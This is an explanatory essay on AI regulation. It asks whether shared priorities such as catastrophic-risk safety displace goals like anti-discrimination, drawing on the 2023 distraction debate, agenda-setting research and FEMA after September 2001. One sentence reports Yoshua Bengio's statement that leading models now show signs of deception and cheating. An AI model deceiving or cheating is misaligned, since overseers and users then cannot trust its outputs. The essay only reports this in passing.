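# Do Agreed AI Safety Priorities Crowd Out Other Regulatory Goals?

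## What AI regulation is for, and what it means for one goal to crowd out another

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws, agency rules and official standards that governments use to control how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. It covers software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces, as well as the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Governments pursue several regulatory goals at once, where a goal is an outcome that lawmakers want a rule to secure. Seven goals recur in the debate, and lawmakers have written rules for all of them.

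| Goal | One rule that serves it |
|---|---|
| Preventing mass harm | California's frontier AI law of 2025 (SB 53) makes developers of the largest models publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
| Preventing discrimination | Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, makes firms take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending |
| Preventing deception and fraud | Maine's chatbot disclosure law makes businesses tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, where customers might think otherwise |
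| Protecting privacy | The EU AI Act bans the indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases |
| Protecting livelihoods | Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives performers a legal claim against unauthorised AI imitations of their voices |
| Limiting pollution | The EU AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models document the models' energy consumption |
| Keeping industry competitive | The EU AI Act makes every member state set up or join a regulatory sandbox, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision |

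Few laws serve a single goal. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which scores policy texts on five attributes, gives the EU AI Act 58 for safety and security and 56 for civil and human rights. It classifies Utah's AI Policy Act under safety and security, although that law's highest score is for civil and human rights. When the scores are this close, any count of "safety laws" and "rights laws" depends a good deal on how the counter classifies mixed laws.

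An agreed priority is a goal that actors with different interests publicly accept as coming first. Once they agree on one, other goals may get less support. Critics make this criticism especially of the emphasis on catastrophic risk (the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm from AI, through misuse or loss of control), bias, and competitiveness.

### The dispute of 2023 over distraction

The best-known candidate for an agreed priority is a one-sentence statement that AI researchers and executives published in May 2023. In it, they called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). More than 350 people signed, including the heads of the rival companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

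Two weeks before the statement appeared, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already responded to Hinton's warnings by asking people to focus on today's problems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, objected to the word "priority". It argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that company leaders who really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres.

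In June the scientific journal *Nature* joined in with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws two complaints from it. The first is that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Scientific American carried the blunter claim that corporate laboratories misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The suspicion about company motives fits Meta less well than some other firms, since Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, also wanted full attention on present problems and doubted the futuristic predictions.

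*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) makes the academic version of the charge. The researchers reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large models and sorted what they found into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They found a "visibility gap" between this range of harms and the focus of the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, which in their view had concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophe. However, they measured only one side of the gap, because they coded the research literature but characterised the policy side from a few prominent initiatives and other critics' writing. A gap between what researchers study and what summits discuss could also have many causes, and the review cannot show whether it would have been narrower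 had nobody talked about extinction.

Price and Connelly (2023) replied to *Nature* within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, and the philosopher Huw Price then developed the reply alone. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Put simply, a risk deserves attention when its probability multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of attending to it. Price's illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Seven people died, whereas the loss at issue with AI is eight billion lives. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on tolerable risk. It follows that people who want to set the AI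 risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. To the objection that this reasoning would let people block anything by citing a far-fetched disaster, Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are nowhere near tiny.

This is a good answer to the charge that catastrophic risk is too speculative to bother with, but a much weaker one to the charge of distraction. Price grants that time and money are finite and recommends addressing short-term and long-term risks together, but offers no evidence on whether attention to one has reduced attention to the other. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise saw no need to choose between them. Blake Richards and colleagues, writing in Noema, sided with the critics but still thought that work on present harms would help against long-term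 ones.

Swoboda and colleagues examined four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, which are more hype and investment, dominance by executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and legislators doing the same. For each they asked whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment did surge, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. On legislators, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk while signing several on deepfakes. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs are likely. Some of their evidence is weak, such as search trends and continued funding for ethics organisations. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter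 calling for a pause in AI training. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested the claim directly in survey experiments.

Much of the 2023 discussion of AI safety could fairly be called speculative, but that is no longer true. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year, and that the signs now include deception and cheating by leading models. *Nature*'s editors titled a 2026 piece *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety*. The complaint about safety priorities has changed too. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the framing around superintelligence. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026)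 reports that safety rules are growing fast, but that these are technical rules about robustness and security, while surveillance, intimidation and discrimination remain under-governed. Critics now object mainly to a focus on technical safety, rather than to speculation about future risks.

### Complaints from the other side

People who worry about catastrophe mostly blame crowding out on the competitiveness frame, which describes AI policy as a contest for economic or strategic leadership and treats rules as a burden. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice", and accuses US officials and AI companies of promoting it for their own convenience. The paper's evidence includes Vice President Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and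 a ten-year ban on state AI rules that passed the US House of Representatives but never became law. Abiri is concerned about disinformation and cyberattacks as well as loss of control, so on this account competitiveness crowds out attention to both present and future harms. A member of Canada's AI strategy task force made a similar complaint in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), saying that four of the thirty members focused on safety and the rest had come to talk about growth. Newsom's veto is another example, since one of his stated reasons was the burden on California's companies in a competitive global market.

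The claim that work on bias displaces work on catastrophic risk has far less published support than the reverse claim. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) discuss the distraction argument alongside the scoping argument, the engineers' objection that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. That objection is about the usefulness of ethics work, not about whether it has taken anything from safety. The two fields also published almost equally at twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, with 2,959 papers on ethics alone and 2,874 on safety alone.

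Open hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is rare in the research literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes their dispute as a struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers by how each treated the other camp. Over 95 per cent did not engage with it, and only 32 papers tried to discredit it. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational. But research papers are a poor guide to what legislators do, and disputes in newspapers may matter more to them than disputes in conference proceedings.

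### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects some causes, harms and remedies and leaves out others. The usual version of the idea comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, whose 1993 article appeared in Danish as *Framing* (2015). Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes his definition, in which to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...". A full frame defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy.

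A program that ranks job applicants can be described as a civil rights, productivity or security matter. In civil rights terms, the danger is that it rejects qualified people because of race or sex, and the remedy is an audit and a right to sue. In productivity terms, the program cuts the cost of hiring, and the danger is a rule that slows its adoption. In security terms, the danger is that a foreign supplier holds the personal data of applicants to defence firms, and the remedy is to restrict the supplier. All three descriptions can be true at once. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that analyse public comments on proposed US rules, includes all three among its twelve frames (as equity and justice, economic cost and benefit, and national security), but the classifier must choose exactly one frame for each claim.

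Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it shaped what readers thought, since readers bring their own ideas. The same word can also belong to different frames. "Safety" in *DOCKET* means accidents and faulty products, in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* it mostly means reliable and secure systems, and at the 2023 summit it also covered catastrophe. The word in a policy title is therefore often not a sign of concern about extinction.

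### Crowding out, and four things that look like it

One goal crowds out, or displaces, another when the second gets less attention, law or enforcement than it would have if the first had not received priority. If *A* is the effort the second goal receives and *A*₀ the effort it would have received otherwise, the amount crowded out is *A*₀ − *A*, whenever that is above zero.

Suppose a legislature holds eight hearings on discriminatory AI in one year and ten in the next, when catastrophic risk has become the agreed priority. If it would otherwise have held fourteen, the priority crowded out four, even though the number of hearings rose. If it would have held ten anyway, the priority crowded out none. So neither Swoboda and colleagues' finding that interest in present harms held steady or grew, nor the gap reported by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, can by itself show whether talk of existential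 risk crowded out attention to present harms. That would require an estimate of *A*₀, the attention present harms would have received without that talk.

Several ordinary developments are mistaken for crowding out when nobody makes the comparison. The most common is a falling share of attention. If interest in AI ethics stayed level after 2022 while coverage of extinction risk multiplied, ethics had a smaller share of a much larger discussion but may have lost nothing.

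Crowding out differs from open reversal, in which a government drops a goal because it opposes it. President Biden's executive order on AI had addressed bias, fraud and job displacement. In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14179 told agencies to undo actions taken under it, and called for AI free of "engineered social agendas". Trump's order also appeals to American leadership in AI, but the administration would very probably have dropped the anti-bias measures even without concerns about competitiveness. It was ending equity programmes across the federal government at the time, including in fields where the United States was not competing with China.

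Some goals never had support that safety priorities could take away. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a list of risks that includes the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient. No major government has made that a regulatory goal, so its absence from a safety law doesn't show that the law displaced anything.

Finally, general law may already serve a goal that AI statutes leave out. California's SB 53 has no provision on biased hiring, but Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, whether a manager or a program makes the selection. Someone who looked only at AI statutes would conclude that the goal had been neglected. How well Title VII serves it depends on whether agencies enforce the law and whether rejected applicants can find out that a program was involved.

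## How a shared priority could push other goals aside

Groups with different aims can agree on a priority while disagreeing about the reasons for it. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) urged people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term harms to seek such agreements deliberately, borrowing the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. These agreements suit cases where somebody needs to act now and the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way.

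One proposed example of a shared priority is a norm of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people may support it because they fear giving criminals new tools, and others because they fear that far more powerful systems will eventually be released openly. Limits on hidden systems that steer what people see and think could likewise attract both privacy advocates and people who fear that some future generation will use such systems to lock in its values permanently.

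Agreements like these favour the goal that the fewest participants object to, though most of them may care more about another goal. A safety researcher, a defence ministry and a large AI company might all support mandatory tests for the most capable models. The researcher fears loss of control, the ministry fears biological weapons, and the company wants one national rule instead of many. None of them needs audits of hiring software, so the agreement leaves them out even if nobody opposes them.

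Vague wording brings in more signatories. Rival executives all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which proposed no policy. But Stix and Maas warn that a phrase such as "responsible AI development" can hide disagreements without leading to any action, whereas a certification scheme with named tests commits people to something. They add that the parties may not know the limits of their agreement, so it can break down when a new question comes up, and that settling early on one policy may cut short the discussion that would have led both camps to a better one. Vague wording can also help or harm goals outside the agreement. Civil rights groups can argue that "safety" includes safety from discrimination, but the officials who apply the text can decide that it doesn't.

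### Limited attention

A priority can most obviously displace other goals by using up an institution's agenda capacity, the limited time, staff and political effort it has for all its issues. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) argued that newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a finite "carrying capacity" for public problems, so problems and the people who promote them compete for places. A problem also needs sustained drama to keep its place, which gives the risk of human extinction from AI an advantage over biased lending algorithms.

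Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned this into a zero-sum theory, in which one issue can rise only if another falls. A network newscast at the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and people whom pollsters allowed to list as many important issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average. In Zhu's model, concern about an issue changes as news coverage recruits people from rival issues and rival coverage draws people away. With one rival, the equation is

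ΔP = b·M·Q − c·N·P

where *P* is the share of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem, *Q* is the share who name its rival, *M* and *N* are the amounts of earlier coverage of the issue and the rival, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly coverage moves people.

Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American polls and news from 1990 and 1991 about the budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. The deficit drew concern away from the war when the federal government shut down, and the war drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait. But news about the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six effects as support for the theory, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The three issues also made up only 40 per cent of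 poll answers, so people may have moved to or from issues that Zhu did not measure.

Thirty years later Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and again found mainly competition. Issues of material security were more likely to compete, while "postmaterialist" issues (roughly, those about rights and quality of life) were more likely to rise together. If AI harms followed that pattern, catastrophic risk and job loss would compete with each other more than privacy and discrimination would. But a pattern among broad national issues may not hold among the harms of one technology.

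Governments can handle more issues at once than a person can. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, distinguish parallel processing, in which specialist committees and agencies work on thousands of issues at the same time, from serial processing, in which Congress as a whole and the president deal with prominent issues one or a few at a time. If limited capacity causes crowding out, it should appear most clearly in floor votes and leaders' speeches, and less in the work of agencies. Time spent on other AI goals should fall as time on the priority rises, even if the people who promote those goals remain just as interested in them. The priority could instead displace issues unrelated to AI, since a Senate that spends a week on catastrophic risk might otherwise have spent it on housing.

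### Evidence, experts and venues

A priority can also displace goals through the definition of the problem, because a frame affects which facts officials treat as evidence. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, describe a policymaker as combining many signals about the world into a rough index:

*L* = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*I*ₖ

Each *I* is an indicator, such as a crime rate or an intelligence report, and each *w* is the weight the policymaker gives it. A weight can be close to zero even when information is plentiful. American policymakers had many signs of trouble in Iraqi prisons, but treated these signs as irrelevant until photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib appeared.

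If regulators define the AI problem as catastrophe, they will commission tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, and may never ask employers for rejection rates by race. A few years later they would have plenty of evidence on pathogens and none on hiring, and someone may take the lack of evidence to mean that hiring is fine. This has happened with other technologies. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes how specialists promoting farm output ignored the environmental effects of pesticides, and how those promoting civilian nuclear power did the same in the name of scientific progress. Similarly, regulators who define the problem as competitiveness could record compliance costs and leave out injuries. Signs of this would be incident forms with no box for some harms, and complaints that officials reject as irrelevant rather than untrue.

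Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, argues that when legislators prioritize an issue, they also promote its advocates and the conflicts around it. Lewallen found that issues with more conflict at the decision stage in Congress also had more separate "views", which members attach to committee reports they disagree with. This link was most reliable for the environment, science and technology, and international affairs. It was short-lived, and because the two kinds of conflict rose at the same time, it is weak evidence about which caused the other.

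Which institution handles an issue matters for a similar reason. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) found in their study of American nuclear policy that some institutions accept a given image of an issue and others do not. Legislators who see AI as a security threat will tend to send it to defence or intelligence committees, whose staff know about weapons and export controls and will call witnesses from those fields, while legislators who see it as a civil rights matter will tend to send it to committees that know employment law. So referrals and witness lists should change before laws do. However, advocates who lose in one venue often try another, and a goal that fails in Congress may succeed in a state legislature. In that case, counting only federal hearings would overstate the loss.

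### Scope, bargains and symbolic laws

A focus on preventing catastrophe can affect which systems and harms a law covers. Lawmakers with this goal need a sign of dangerous capability that they can measure before anything goes wrong, and many have chosen a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A program that ranks job applicants may need only a tiny fraction of that, so the law would not cover it even if it wrongly rejected many people. The EU AI Act also has a compute threshold, for systemic risk, but it has separate rules for uses such as hiring.

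A narrow law displaces other goals only if lawmakers would otherwise have written a wider one, or if it blocks other laws. If neither is true, lawmakers can still pursue those goals in other bills. The best evidence of displacement would be early drafts that covered smaller systems, together with records showing that the sponsors narrowed the bill to concentrate on the shared priority. Complaints that a regulator rejects for lack of jurisdiction reveal a gap in coverage, but not how it arose.

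Bargaining leaves a clearer record. A bill that requires safety tests for the largest models and audits for hiring software might be a few votes short. Legislators close to employers could offer their votes in exchange for dropping the audits, and the sponsors might accept because they care more about the tests. The audits would then disappear between two drafts, just as named legislators changed sides. Even so, the bargain would have set the audits back only if they could have become law another way.

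The last mechanism is symbolic satisfaction. In the 1960s the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that governments often calm the public with reassuring gestures while organised interests get the material benefits. On this account, a legislature passes one well-publicised AI law, voters conclude that it has dealt with AI, and pressure for further laws fades, even for harms the law does not cover. If so, public concern and the number of new bills should drop soon after the law passes, while complaints about the uncovered harms continue at the same rate. If the complaints also fell, the simpler explanation would be that the problem had shrunk.

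### How a priority could help other goals

Economists call two goods complements when having more of one raises the value of the other, as with printers and ink. Regulatory goals for AI could be complements too.

Alarm about one harm may spread to others. In Zhu's recession result, for example, stories about a war made people worry more about the economy. Similarly, someone who reads that experts fear losing control of AI may also trust an AI system less to decide on a loan. If so, polls would show concern about catastrophe and discrimination rising together, most of all among people who had seen the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments examine this link directly. Activists may pass on concerns in the same way. *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* (Ring-Ramirez and Earl, 2021) studies how social movements set agendas for one another.

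A new frame can also bring neglected evidence into a debate. American nuclear policy had few critics while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the small group that controlled the policy began to lose its hold when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. New participants often bring their own concerns. If talk of catastrophe makes legislators doubt that AI companies can regulate themselves, it may also help the case for bias audits. Civil rights witnesses would then appear more often at hearings that were originally about safety.

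Advocates for different AI goals may also achieve more by working together. Stix and Maas think that near-term and long-term camps weaken both causes when they treat attention as zero-sum, because policymakers come to see them as rival interest groups rather than a body of experts. They cite the 2003 public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over what nanotechnology could do, which they think made the field miss a chance to win political support for responsible development. They contrast it with the scientists who agreed on opposing anti-ballistic missile defences and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited them. These are a few selected cases, and the missile scientists succeeded by agreeing on concrete policy goals, so their example is weak evidence about what happens to causes left out of such an agreement. Better evidence for AI would be letters and coalitions in which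 safety and civil rights groups supported each other's provisions.

Institutions built for one goal can serve others. A government that wants to test models for dangerous capabilities has to hire people who understand models, get legal access to the models and set up a channel for reporting incidents. An agency that investigates discrimination needs all three. Baumgartner and colleagues note that institutions created during a burst of attention often outlast it. But they can serve other goals only if someone extends their remit. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which doesn't help a worker who discovers a biased hiring model unless lawmakers widen the protection. Signs of such an extension would be amendments that add new harms to an existing reporting scheme, and staff who move from one kind of case to the other.

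A priority can also open a policy window, a short period when public attention, a workable proposal and political motive coincide. Sponsors of older bills on deepfakes or privacy may find that colleagues who want to be seen acting on AI will now vote for them. To test this, a researcher would look for bills on other goals that predate the priority, had stalled, and passed in the same session. Bargaining can add goals as well as remove them. *The Great Broadening*, by Jones, Theriault and Whyman, covers the expansion of the US federal agenda from the late 1950s through the 1970s. In the Policy Agenda podcast's episode on the book, they described a largely unspoken deal of those years, in which each party let the other pursue its own issues. The deal broke down as Republicans came to object to the growth of government, so it may be a poor guide to a polarised Congress.

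### A small model of capacity

Suppose an institution has capacity *C*, such as the staff hours it can give to AI in a year, and a shared priority takes *p* of it. The other goals share *C* − *p*. If *C* is fixed, they lose exactly *p*, but they need not lose anything if *C* grows.

Now let capacity grow with the priority, by *g* hours for each hour that the priority takes. If *C*₀ is what capacity would have been without the priority, then *C* = *C*₀ + *gp*, and the others share *C*₀ + *gp* − *p*. The number of hours displaced is the difference between *C*₀ and that sum:

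displacement = (1 − *g*)*p*

With *C*₀ = 100 and *p* = 30, the results are:

| How capacity responds | Total hours | Left for other goals | Hours displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (*g* = 0) | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Grows by half of *p* (*g* = 0.5) | 115 | 85 | 15 |
| Grows by all of *p* (*g* = 1) | 130 | 100 | 0 |
| Grows by more than *p* (*g* = 1.5) | 145 | 115 | None; others gain 15 |

When *g* = 1, the other goals' share of the total drops from 100 to 77 per cent, although they lose no hours. Displacement falls further, to (1 − *g* − *s*)*p*, if a fraction *s* of the hours spent on the priority also serves other goals, as the hours of shared testing staff might. With *g* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, the other goals lose 9 hours instead of 15.

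*g* should include only growth that the priority itself causes, because budgets tend to rise anyway. Jones and Baumgartner estimate that a typical US federal programme has grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1947. If civil rights enforcement would have grown at that rate without the priority, a flat budget for it could be a sign of crowding out.

*g* probably differs between institutions, since floor time in a legislature is close to fixed, while an agency can hire more staff. The number of topics in US lawmaking hearings peaked in the late 1970s and then fell, but according to the podcast, laws went on covering about as many topics as before because Congress put more into each law. Capacity can also grow along with a priority, as federal spending on crime did. Press coverage, public concern and hearings on crime all rose together in the late 1960s, Congress passed a major crime law in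 1968, and spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Those figures cover only crime and justice, so they don't show whether the extra money came from other programmes.

An agency's capacity also takes time to grow. In the first year after a priority appears, the agency has to move existing staff to it, and its other goals may lose the full 30 hours. If the legislature then pays for new posts, those goals may have their 100 hours back by the third year. Whether a researcher finds crowding out can therefore depend on which year they study.

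## Crowding out measured in other areas of government

Governments had to choose between priorities such as defence, the economy and disaster relief long before they had AI policies, so researchers can compare what governments did before and after a priority took hold. The broadest comparison uses the speeches in which leaders announce their plans for the year.

### Speeches in six countries

*Effects of the Core Functions of Government* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) analyzes these annual speeches, such as the State of the Union address in the United States and the monarch's speech in the United Kingdom. It covers the UK (1945–2008), the Netherlands (1945–2007), the United States (1946–2005), Denmark (1953–2006), France (1958–2006) and Spain (1982–2007). Coders divided the speeches into about 50,000 policy statements and assigned them to 19 topics. The researchers then scored each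 year's attention diversity, meaning how evenly the government spread its attention over the topics. The score, Shannon entropy, is 0 if one topic fills the whole speech and 2.94 if all 19 get equal space. Country averages ranged from 1.80 in France to 2.44 in the Netherlands.

The researchers expected a speech to become narrower when more of it covered five core functions of the state: the economy, defence, international affairs, government operations, and law and order. For each topic, they estimated how the diversity score changed with the topic's share of the speech. They controlled for the previous year's score, the length of the speech, the party in power and lasting differences between countries.

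| Topic | Change in diversity when the topic gains ten percentage points |
|---|---|
| International affairs | −0.10 |
| Economy | −0.06 |
| Defence | −0.05 |
| Government operations | −0.05 |
| Law and order | +0.05 (not significant at the 5 per cent level) |
| Environment | +0.14 |
| Education | +0.16 |
| Health | +0.18 |

Four of the five core topics narrowed the agenda, as expected. The effects were modest. Ten extra points on defence changed US scores by about a sixth of their standard deviation of 0.33. The effects also faded, as only about a third of a change in diversity carried over to the next year, which would leave about an eighth after two years. Whether the left or the right governed made no systematic difference.

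Jennings and colleagues conclude that core issues crowd out other issues but not one another. But the result for defence depends on including the United States. When they excluded that country, the estimate became positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The pattern is also partly arithmetic. Shares of a speech add up to 100 per cent, so a topic can grow only if others shrink. Growth in a topic that already fills more than roughly a tenth of a typical speech will usually lower the diversity score, while growth in a smaller topic will raise it. Core topics are large, so their growth would tend to lower the score even if governments gave them no special precedence. The researchers deny that size alone explains the result, but their regressions do not separate size from precedence. The score also doesn't show which topics lost space. The study is good evidence that leaders' speeches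 narrow when large issues grow, but weak evidence about what happens to any particular goal, or to laws and budgets.

### US emergency management after September 2001

The history of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows in more detail what a priority can replace. FEMA supports the state and local governments that lead disaster response in the United States. *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?* (Birkland and Waterman, 2008) describes how FEMA spent the 1980s preparing mainly for nuclear war. Its director from 1985 to 1989 ranked earthquake, hurricane and flood programmes last.

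After FEMA responded slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, a former state emergency manager, to run it. Witt turned the agency towards natural disasters and promoted mitigation, which means reducing damage in advance, such as by adopting building codes or moving houses off floodplains. In 1997 FEMA started Project Impact, which paid for this work in local communities.

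After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress merged 22 agencies, including FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security. FEMA's director lost formal access to the president and reported instead through the department's secretary. Many senior staff left. Congress also moved preparedness, which covers planning, training and exercises, from FEMA to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, a separate part of the department. That office had begun in the Justice Department in 1998 as a source of training and equipment for terrorist incidents. *The Disaster after 9/11*, a critique of the reorganisation, argues that the merger displaced the agencies' missions.

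Emergency managers had long favoured an "all-hazards" approach, in which one set of plans covers floods, accidents and attacks. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland (2009) argues that the government replaced this with a framework built for terrorism and then tried to apply it to every hazard. For example, the Department of Homeland Security used 15 scenarios supplied by the White House to decide what emergency crews should be able to do, and 12 of those scenarios were terrorist attacks.

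The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined preparedness funding in two 2005 reports whose titles begin *Homeland Security*. In February, GAO reported that the Office for Domestic Preparedness's grants to states and some cities had risen from about $91 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $2.7 billion in 2003. In July, it found that almost three-quarters of the money Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security for first responders (police, fire and medical crews) in 2005 went to three programmes explicitly aimed at terrorism. Legislation and presidential directives required this emphasis.

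That share doesn't by itself show that terrorism displaced anything. All-hazards grants also grew substantially between 2001 and 2005, only more slowly. The budget that the administration proposed for 2006 is better evidence, because the total hardly changed:

| First-responder grants | 2005, approved by Congress | 2006, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at terrorism | almost $2.4 billion | about $2.6 billion |
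| All hazards | about $960 million | about $720 million |

With no growth in funding, the proposal raised one budget line by about $200 million and cut the other by about $240 million. Most of the cut would have fallen on grants to fire departments, which were to drop from $715 million to $500 million, so the clearest trade-off in the figures concerned ordinary firefighting rather than hurricanes.

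Some of the terrorism money also helped with other hazards. GAO judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list, such as search and rescue, were needed for both attacks and natural or accidental disasters. Local officials looked for equipment they could use for both, and one wanted to keep it from "rotting on the shelf". The department said it had made its 2005 rules more flexible to allow this. In the capacity model above, a good part of the effort spent on the priority also served other goals. Even so, 31 of the 39 departments that answered a question about the federal training, exercises and grants disagreed that these focused on all hazards. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the proportion may not hold nationally.

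Mitigation lost more, but terrorism was not the only reason. The Bush administration ended Project Impact in 2001, before the attacks. According to Birkland, FEMA's general counsel told a workshop that year that the administration saw little value in what it considered frivolous community-building. Hardly anyone had evaluated the programme, so its supporters had little evidence to defend it. This was an open reversal of policy rather than crowding out. Congress then cut funding for mitigation grants and required larger local contributions, while FEMA's leaders did little to defend the grants. Birkland thinks the attacks reinforced a decline that had already begun, but nobody has estimated how much of it the terrorism priority caused.

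### How much this explains about Hurricane Katrina

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans, and federal help came slowly. Birkland and Waterman blame the focus on homeland security at least as much as the division of duties between federal, state and local government. Their best evidence is the National Response Plan, which was only months old. Its drafters had catastrophic terrorism in mind and consulted FEMA and the states little. It was more than 400 pages long, and local responders could not understand parts of it. According to Downsizing Government's *Hurricane Katrina*, a web page critical of the federal response, a House inquiry found that federal agencies were unfamiliar to varying degrees with their roles under the plan. Any new plan might have caused some of that confusion, but this one came out of the homeland security reorganisation.

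Other explanations have nothing to do with terrorism. The administration's review argued that a storm of this size would have overwhelmed anyone, including the FEMA of the 1990s. Several disaster researchers replied that the old agency would have held up better. Birkland notes that the mayor of New Orleans and his staff failed to carry out the city's emergency plan. The Army Corps of Engineers built floodwalls with structural weaknesses after failing to persuade the local water board to install floodgates on the city's drainage canals. Engineers had designed the walls before 2001, so the later shift of priorities in Washington cannot explain their design. Downsizing Government puts part of the blame on political appointees with little experience of disasters, a problem FEMA also had in the 1980s.

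The displacement account has most trouble explaining FEMA's effective response in 2004, a year before Katrina, when four hurricanes hit Florida in quick succession. The agency had already joined the Department of Homeland Security by then. Birkland and Waterman consider the comparison misleading, since each storm was much smaller than Katrina and Florida was better prepared than Louisiana. President Bush also had an election to win and remembered the political damage that Hurricane Andrew had done in Florida. These are fair points, but they imply that the loss of capacity would show only in a catastrophe, and Katrina was the only one to observe. The terrorism priority probably made federal planning worse and the early response more confused, but it does not explain why New Orleans flooded.

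The effect on state and local governments seems to have been smaller. The Rockefeller Institute (2009) published an analysis arguing that conventional federalism in emergency management survived the Bush presidency, despite the administration's talk of transformation. This fits GAO's interviews, in which 61 departments said their own emergency plans still covered the full range of hazards.

### Displacement that people expected and did not find

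May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009), in *Widespread Policy Disruption*, studied US policy fields concerned with public risks over 25 years and found that even a shock as large as September 2001 disrupted only some of them. Terrorism caught policymakers' attention in several fields, but policymaking did not increase in all of them. The involvement of federal agencies also changed less than the huge reorganisation suggested. They argue that policy subsystems, the specialist networks of committees, agencies and interest groups that run each field from day to day, absorbed much of the shock. This is what we would expect from the earlier distinction between serial and parallel processing.

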